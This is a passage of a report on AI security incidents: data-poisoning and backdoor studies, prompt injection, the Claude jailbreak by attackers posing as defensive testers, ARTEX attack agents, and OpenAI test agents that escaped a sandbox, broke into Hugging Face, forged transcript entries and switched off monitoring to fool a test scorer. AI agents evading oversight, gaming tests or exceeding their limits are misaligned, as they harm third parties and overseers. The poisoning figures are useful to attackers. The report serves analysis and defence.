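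At every model size, 250 documents reliably created the backdoor, but 100 did not. The team measured damage to the output by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

For the largest model, the poisoned share was tiny:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 poisoned tokens
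- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens per parameter = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent, or about one token in 620,000

If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number needed may stay nearly constant as models grow because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

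Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour to plant, and users would notice it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the data used to refine an already trained model, so that it complied with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But outsiders usually have less access to that data than to the public web.

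The study did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The models were also small by current standards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest one tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak secrets.

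### Do harmful backdoors survive later training?

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine when it encountered the trigger.

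The table shows how often the finished agents issued the harmful command when 0.1 percent of the initial training data was poisoned. One kind of trigger could occur naturally in a target's own files, while the other was an odd string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Model's parameters | Natural trigger | Odd string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 percent of prompts | 2.1 percent |
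| 1.7 billion | 51.9 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 4 billion | 92.7 percent | 10.5 percent |

The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. Larger models were more vulnerable. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

These results required far more poison than the gibberish experiment. At 0.1 percent, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used in their 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 shorter documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. The largest agent then issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts with the odd string, though this figure comes from a single model. The gibberish experiment therefore does not show that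 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker wants.

Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so this one is not an independent replication. It also used the same amount of training text for all three models, so it does not test the claim that the number of documents stays constant as datasets grow.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Later training on clean data removed more of this bias from their largest model than from their smallest. With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The later training cut that difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it cut the difference from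 18.6 points to 7.4.

The two findings may be compatible. Later training can correct a general preference because it covers the kind of ordinary questions that the preference affects. A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, which clean training data is unlikely to include. If this explanation is right, later training is less effective against backdoors, which testers are also less likely to see.

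### Getting poison past the filters

The experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get it through a developer's collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for text posted in the comment sections of web pages:

- 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments.
- 71.9 percent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
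- 5.5 percent of those survived the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these together gives a chance of about 0.13 percent per page. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which the researchers think an attacker could do with automated commenting. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages, so the estimate leaves out some of real websites' defences against automated posting. It also rests on one publicly available set of filters, and the large companies may use better ones.

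Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted claims. The attack Souly and colleagues demonstrated may therefore be easier to stop than false statements in ordinary prose.

Once poison is in the data, tests of a model's general quality are unlikely to reveal it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their data grew. The damage roughly followed this rule:

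relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. The damage shrinks as ε gets smaller. The researchers did not test backdoors, and they used larger shares than backdoor studies do, so the rule is only a rough guide at 0.00016 percent. But Hu and colleagues also found that their poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

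Searching for a well-chosen trigger by trial and error is impractical. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a developer testing a million a day would need more than 2,700 years to get through them all.

### Did planted text change DeepSeek R1?

In late January 2025, a short prompt that named a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, got DeepSeek's R1 model to drop its restrictions. Pliny had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing website GitHub. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concluded that DeepSeek had poisoned its own model by training R1 on this collection. It based this conclusion on the prompt working without an internet connection, when R1 could not have looked the collection up.

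R1's training data plausibly included a popular public collection, but the evidence that the collection caused R1's behaviour is much weaker. The two writers presented no training data and reported no control test, such as replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If R1 had still dropped its restrictions, the collection would probably have had nothing to do with it, because the prompt also told the model outright to free itself. Pliny also had an interest in the conclusion, since it made his work look more influential.

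Banerjee and Aarne (2026) nevertheless write in *AI Integrity* that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, and they cite the episode as proof that such attacks already happen. Even if they are right about the cause, it is an odd example of an attack, because the person who typed the prompt wanted R1 to drop its restrictions, and neither Figueroa nor Pliny the Liberator reports harm to any other customer.

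### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and spread across 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to an audit by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

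The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected that the network was publishing for chatbots more than for people and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The evidence for this motive is indirect. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers claim only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda.

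Studies disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. The researchers sent 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern to four chatbots. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, as quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers concluded that chatbots refer to such sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject, a gap known as a data void.

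The two rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard's choice of claims would tend to produce a higher figure, and the other study was small. Neither study shows that anyone corrupted a model's training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it has just found. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help show whether the answers came from training or from search.

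Text from state-controlled outlets reaches training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb, a public collection of web text that developers use for training. Not all of these articles are propaganda, and their presence does not show how much they change a model's answers. As a precaution, at least one group of developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

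A chatbot's false answer about the news does some harm to the person who asked. But the audits used questions that researchers chose, so they show little about how many ordinary users received false answers or acted on them.

### Tampered models on public hubs

Tampering with an open-weight model is easier than poisoning a developer's data. An attacker can download the model, train it to misbehave, and upload the altered copy to a public hub, where programmers may mistake it for a safe version.

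AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher working alone made backdoored models, using one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training for each. When the researcher asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, every output contained malicious code. This shows that such a model takes little time and hardware to make, but it is not evidence that criminals or governments have distributed one.

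Tampering did reach customers in the Cursor breach, but that attack changed a coding extension and left the model itself alone.

### Prompt injection corrupts a model during use

Prompt injection changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the attacker does not have to wait for the developer to train a new version. The effect normally ends when the attacker's text is no longer in the model's context.

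Soon after the R1 episode, Pliny demonstrated this kind of flaw in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. He said an 11-word prompt had led the model to use its search tool, find instructions he had posted online months earlier, and follow them. The chatbot then produced obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack he would classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the model had found the text through a search. The two kinds of attack can look the same to a user, which is a reason for caution about R1 too.

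Pliny was testing the model himself, and The Stack reports no harm to customers. The same weakness would be more serious in a workplace assistant, which might use an employee's permissions to follow a stranger's hidden instructions. Simonovich worried more about programmers, who could unknowingly build a malicious component into their own product because a model recommended it.

Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs thought it would be incredibly difficult to break into Google's or OpenAI's training data, and much easier to corrupt the outside sources that their models consult.

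### Would a backdoored model be worse than a stolen one?

A thief who copies a government's AI model gains its abilities, but the government's own copy still works as before. A backdoor can turn the government's copy against it while officials continue to trust it. Banerjee and Aarne use this kind of danger to argue that tampering deserves more attention than it gets. They give several examples:

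- An intelligence system could consistently underestimate an enemy's strength.
- A coding agent could add subtle flaws to the software behind critical infrastructure.
- A military drone could work normally in tests, then refuse to attack anything that carries a particular visual marker.

The danger grows as governments rely more on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year ending August 2023.

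Withdrawing a backdoored model would not undo the work it had already done. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence has corrupted a leading coding agent, and its developer takes nine months to find out. The government and companies then have to rewrite years of software because they can no longer tell which parts are safe. If a backdoored model had helped an intelligence agency write assessments, the agency would similarly struggle to tell which ones it could trust.

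Stealing a model benefits an attacker more reliably than poisoning its training data, because a stolen model works immediately. An outsider who poisons public data doesn't know whether the poison will get past the filters or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". They expect better results from poisoning the data used in later training, but most of that data is private, so the attacker would generally need an insider at the company.

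Someone with that much access might also be able to steal the model. A state could then test its backdoor on the stolen copy before relying on it, so model theft and backdoors are partly the same problem.

Users can also limit the damage a backdoor does. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents, giving them few permissions and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These measures suit a coding agent, because a person can block a harmful command. They are less useful for an intelligence system that slightly understates an enemy's strength, since no single output has to look suspicious. The argument that a backdoor would be worse than theft is therefore strongest for intelligence analysis and for weapons that might fail only when a war begins. It is weaker where the main fear is that a stolen model would give many people dangerous abilities.

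There is no public case of a state planting a backdoor in a model used by an intelligence service or the military. Banerjee and Aarne's only real-world example is R1, which involved neither. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a good one would stay dormant and a government that found it might keep it secret. If an analyst starts with a 10 percent estimate that such a backdoor exists, and thinks a real one would have a 95 percent chance of staying out of the news, the lack of a public case should lower the estimate only to about 9.5 percent. The estimate still depends almost entirely on the analyst's starting guess. The experiments cannot settle the question either, because they measure how poisoning affects small models, not whether any state has done it. Banerjee and Aarne propose having security companies try to poison frontier models in government-run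 exercises, which would at least show how difficult the attack is at full scale.

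## What happened when AI companies' own agents broke into other systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They took credentials, private code and a small amount of customer data, and also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas most of the breaches described so far began with a person who wanted something from the victim.

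### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses on its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents escaped the test environment through previously unknown flaws in a software service that the environment relied on.

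*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of the participants. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

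Most of the agents therefore took no part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Contact with other agents seems to have made them much more likely to join, although most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat.

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. OpenAI said in a technical report published on 26 August that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Its reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier,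 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour.

| | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Agents ran commands on 41 servers and fully controlled at least one machine | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster |
| Secrets | Credentials for cloud accounts, code storage, the private network and the staff messaging system | Access tokens for cloud services, including the one that stores secrets |
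| Data and code | Four private code repositories, five customer datasets, records of search queries | No effect on customer data, according to OpenAI |
| Changes | Agents edited a private code repository, but the change never went into use | Agents created 22 administrator accounts and replaced a trusted software image with their own; OpenAI found no sign that any other job ran it |
| Disruption | Staff rebuilt servers and replaced credentials | An internal service failed on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face |

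The agents took little of what they could reach. The five datasets appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. A criminal or spy with the same credentials might have tried to alter those models to reach the organisations that use them.

The agents also left some of the private data in public places. One copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another uploaded a private 16-megabyte archive in encrypted pieces. Along the way, agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used an outside storage account to hold stolen credentials. OpenAI said it had found no damage to the storage company beyond that account, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

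### How OpenAI learned of it

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which is one of the six Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distillation. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved or who was running it.

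On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

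OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended, and only because agents went on to attack OpenAI itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the failed service. They closed the route they knew about and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

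OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents had built a message board. Some staff had seen one in May, so part of the failure was that this information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

### Where OpenAI and METR disagree

OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators agree that the research model carried out most of the attack and that tasks with no known solution helped trigger it, but they differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find the test's solutions online, and Hugging Face also concluded that they were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

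Many agents could already produce the answer the test required. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got the answer, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this explanation, and adds that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

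How to prevent a repeat depends on the agent's motive. If the agent was stealing test answers, the company can store them somewhere safer. But an agent that is trying to fool its examiner may attack any system that holds clues about the test, and the company can't easily list those systems in advance.

The two reports also conflict over whether agents altered the records of what they did. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7 percent), where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the examples they saw were small tests, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but the altered transcripts were the ones it had given the investigators. More skilful forgeries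 would have been harder to find.

METR's investigation makes OpenAI's account more credible, but it was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions with the investigators, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they said the agents were often unreliable. They took no payment and said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face's server logs are better independent evidence of the attack itself because OpenAI did not produce them.

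### Was a badly built test to blame?

OpenAI describes the break-in as an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its figures partly support this view. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved before. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way out.

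The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and its preliminary finding was that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction might not have prevented the attack. As a crude estimate, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that started the attack.

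California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). On this view, OpenAI is still responsible even though the agents escaped because of a faulty test, since the company built that test.

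OpenAI's findings also show that the problem went beyond one test. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to break into an internal service because it could not open the files it needed. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as training went on. Some of these attempts earned the model a reward, which made it more likely to try again. Agents at Hugging Face noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and then carried on. OpenAI concluded that the models' behaviour was as much to blame as its own security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

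The faulty test therefore explains much of when and where the attack happened, but much less of why so many agents joined it. A company that repairs only its test environment relies on the next model not finding another flaw. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for about a day after testing resumed.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to The Decoder, Anthropic also reported that its agents had escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. "Incident" here can include an agent looking up an answer it should not have seen, which is much less serious than taking over another company's servers.

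The largest published figure for OpenAI comes from the company itself, which told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had disclosed only 27 of these cases to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were losses of control, not 80 confirmed attacks. Still, a count that high makes it harder to describe the Hugging Face case as an outlier, except in its scale.

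The most serious of the other allegations for national security is California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If that is right, OpenAI's agents reached a foreign government's data a month before they entered Hugging Face. California also cites incidents involving software repositories and government databases.

In early October, after the August reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta noted this disclosure in the lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Agents with this ability weaken monitoring, the defence that eventually exposed the July attack.

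### What OpenAI shut down

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests within a day of the 19 July alert. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved and had locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its frontier models.

On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down. RAND warned about forgotten copies of a model's weights because of the risk of theft, but a company also has to find every copy if it wants to switch off a dangerous model.

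The shutdown limited outside scrutiny. The METR and Redwood investigators could read the main model's transcripts but could not question the model or run it again, so they could not test how it would behave under other conditions.

### Who is liable when nobody ordered the attack?

An AI agent entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and copied data, and staff had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, as they would after any other security breach. But because no person acted maliciously, the question of who can be held responsible changes, since laws against hacking were written for people who intend to break in.

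Schneier asked why the US government had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988. But prosecutors could show that its author, Robert Morris, intended to enter other people's computers. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. Ignoring warnings looks more like recklessness, which is harder to prosecute under a law about intentional access.

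In a civil suit filed in September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit organisation, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. The suit relies on another state law, in force since 1 January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even without that defence, the court may still have to decide what OpenAI knew and when, because the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access or causes it. The warnings from May to July would then be important evidence.

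California's suit, filed on 16 November, avoids some of this difficulty. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. He wants the court to order secure testing and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

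The fines would matter less than such an order. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Counting each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. Counting individual customers who were misled could make the total far larger, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

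### Could a government mistake an accident for an attack?

Schneier also thought there would have been an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

The evidence available in the first days would not have shown who was behind the attack. Investigators often identify attackers by the tools and servers they use, but these agents worked through computers belonging to uninvolved organisations, and Hugging Face thought their software resembled a tool for security research. Four days after the announcement, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent system. The agents' aims would not have identified them either, because they collected cloud credentials, private code and access to staff messages, all of which a foreign intelligence service would also want.

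The two companies solved the case by comparing stolen credentials. Both had reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI was willing to admit what it found. A Chinese company that discovered its agents inside an American hospital network, or an American company in the reverse position, might face pressure from its own government to say nothing. Even if the company confessed promptly, the other government might not believe it, because a state that had ordered an attack could also call it a failed test. A US-China channel for AI incidents could deliver the confession faster, but the receiving government would still need evidence, such as complete logs, to believe it.

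Under international law, states are generally responsible for hackers they direct or control, but not for a private company's accident. The victim can apply that distinction only once it knows which of the two it is dealing with. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work until 20 July, and a government under attack might have to decide how to respond more quickly.

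## How far have AI-related breaches reached into governments and critical infrastructure?

Attackers have used AI to break into government office and data systems. US agencies say that hackers have used AI-written programs to read and change data on industrial controllers. The most destructive attacks on infrastructure in 2026 spoiled food and wrecked machinery, but no evidence has emerged that AI helped the hackers.

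An intruder in a water company's email system is still a long way from the pumps. It therefore helps to grade each breach by the furthest of three steps that the evidence supports:

1. Entry to office or data systems, such as email, personal records or payments.
2. Entry to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.
3. A changed physical process, such as a warmer freezer or a different dose of chlorine.

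The first step takes ordinary hacking. The second usually requires a way across the barrier between the office network and the machinery. The third requires sending a command that the equipment will carry out and that does some harm.

| Incident | Furthest step | Role of AI | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign reported by Anthropic, 2025 | Office or data systems | Tool | A small number of breaches among about 30 targets |
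| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Office or data systems | Tool | Attempts to log in to an industrial gateway failed |
| Australian government websites, June 2026 | Office or data systems, as California alleges | Intruder | Non-public data |
| Water systems in Minnesota, July 2026 | Operational technology | None reported | 30 community systems |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Operational technology | Tool | Reading and writing data; no confirmed physical damage |
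| US agencies, November 2026 | Office or data systems | Tool, according to officials | Still unclear |
| Israeli food plant, spring 2026 | Changed physical process | None reported | Destroyed compressors |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Changed physical process | Claimed without evidence | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires |

No attacker in these cases breached an AI model that an agency or utility relied on. AI was the intruder only in the Australian case, which involves OpenAI, the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

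### The November breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of breaching several government agencies. According to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, the hackers allegedly used ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents to carry out break-ins. The table combines that account with an earlier summary of the breaches by the technology site Hackaday (2026).

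| System | What the agency or officials said | Reported link to ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to study news, social media and other open sources | The breach involved no classified information, and the agencies have resolved it | Yes |
| National Crime Information Center, the FBI's crime database | The FBI is investigating | Yes |
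| Agriculture Department's system for paying farmers | Hackers accessed it | Yes |
| The Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command | A low-impact intrusion | Yes |
| The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | Someone accessed a "limited subset" of its systems, and it took some offline | None |

All five are office or data systems, but they can still be useful to a spy. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress pointed out that an intruder can learn from analysts' searches what US intelligence is interested in and what it is overlooking, without ever opening a classified file. Investigators have not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

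It is also unclear whether the breaches were part of one operation. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials and specialists found so many simultaneous intrusions unusual, but could not say whether China's activity differed from its earlier opportunistic probing. Hackaday saw no sign of coordination.

The attribution to China comes from unnamed officials. In its 13 November alert about ARTEX, the FBI did not link the program to these breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but this does not establish that the same group entered the US agencies. Anyone can obtain a copy of ARTEX, so traces of it on a server are very weak evidence of who was there. A convincing attribution would need other evidence, such as servers or stolen accounts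 that investigators had already tied to a Chinese group.

China denies the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, called it "politically motivated disinformation". The embassy also called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times. President Trump played the matter down, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us."

There is firmer evidence that attackers are using this kind of tool against US agencies in general. On 30 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar programs. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been, according to MeriTalk's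 *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. It is also unclear from CISA's statement how far the attackers got, so an "incident" at a power company could be an intrusion into its billing system.

### How ARTEX speeds up an attack

A Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released a tool called ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. He said it was for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands. Its agents then search for exposed systems, try to exploit known flaws, extend their access and copy data, with little further input from the user.

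ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. DeepSeek's Flash models led because they were capable, fairly cheap and complied without noticeable resistance when the user described the job as penetration testing. Li withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

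In its November alert, the FBI said that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. It also cited more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the web pages used to control the program, that were visible on the public internet in early November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes this count to the security company Censys. It is a count of installations, so it does not show how many attackers or victims there are. One criminal might run several consoles, and some may belong to legitimate testers. The count also leaves out consoles behind firewalls, which Censys could not see.

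CISA says these AI agents use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as human hackers. They differ in speed and scale. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert may arrive within seconds, while the decision to switch off an important system can still take an hour. He also expects agents to examine small or obscure organisations that skilled human attackers never had time for. But their speed also makes agents easier to detect, and Ireland's cybersecurity agency expects them to stumble into decoy systems that defenders set up to catch intruders.

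Most AI-powered hacking attempts seem to fail, but a tool that fails nine times out of ten can still do a lot of damage if each attempt costs almost nothing. The best-known case began in October with a breach of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which companies use to store copies of their data. Some reports say the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 of the service's customers, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes "attempted sign-ins". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, or about 7 percent. It also reports that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. Both counts of victims are minimums, and The Vanguard USA gives a much higher figure for Vapor Panda, about 140 targets breached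 in 11 days.

Criminals use ARTEX too. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. Amazon's researchers found another group that used stolen AI keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

A year before the US agency breaches, Anthropic described a similar operation that used its own model. In mid-September 2025 its investigators noticed odd activity in Claude Code, its coding tool. They concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that few of the attempts succeeded.

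The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security company on a defensive test and divided the job into steps that looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and called the campaign the first reported large-scale cyberattack with so little human involvement, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

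These claims warrant caution, partly because Anthropic investigated the misuse of its own product and had an interest both in reassuring customers and in showing how capable Claude was. Claude also sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so its own record of the operation, including any note that it had found a working password, is unreliable. The share of the work Claude did is also a poor measure of AI's importance, because people chose the targets and approved the major decisions, which may have been the most difficult 10 to 20 percent.

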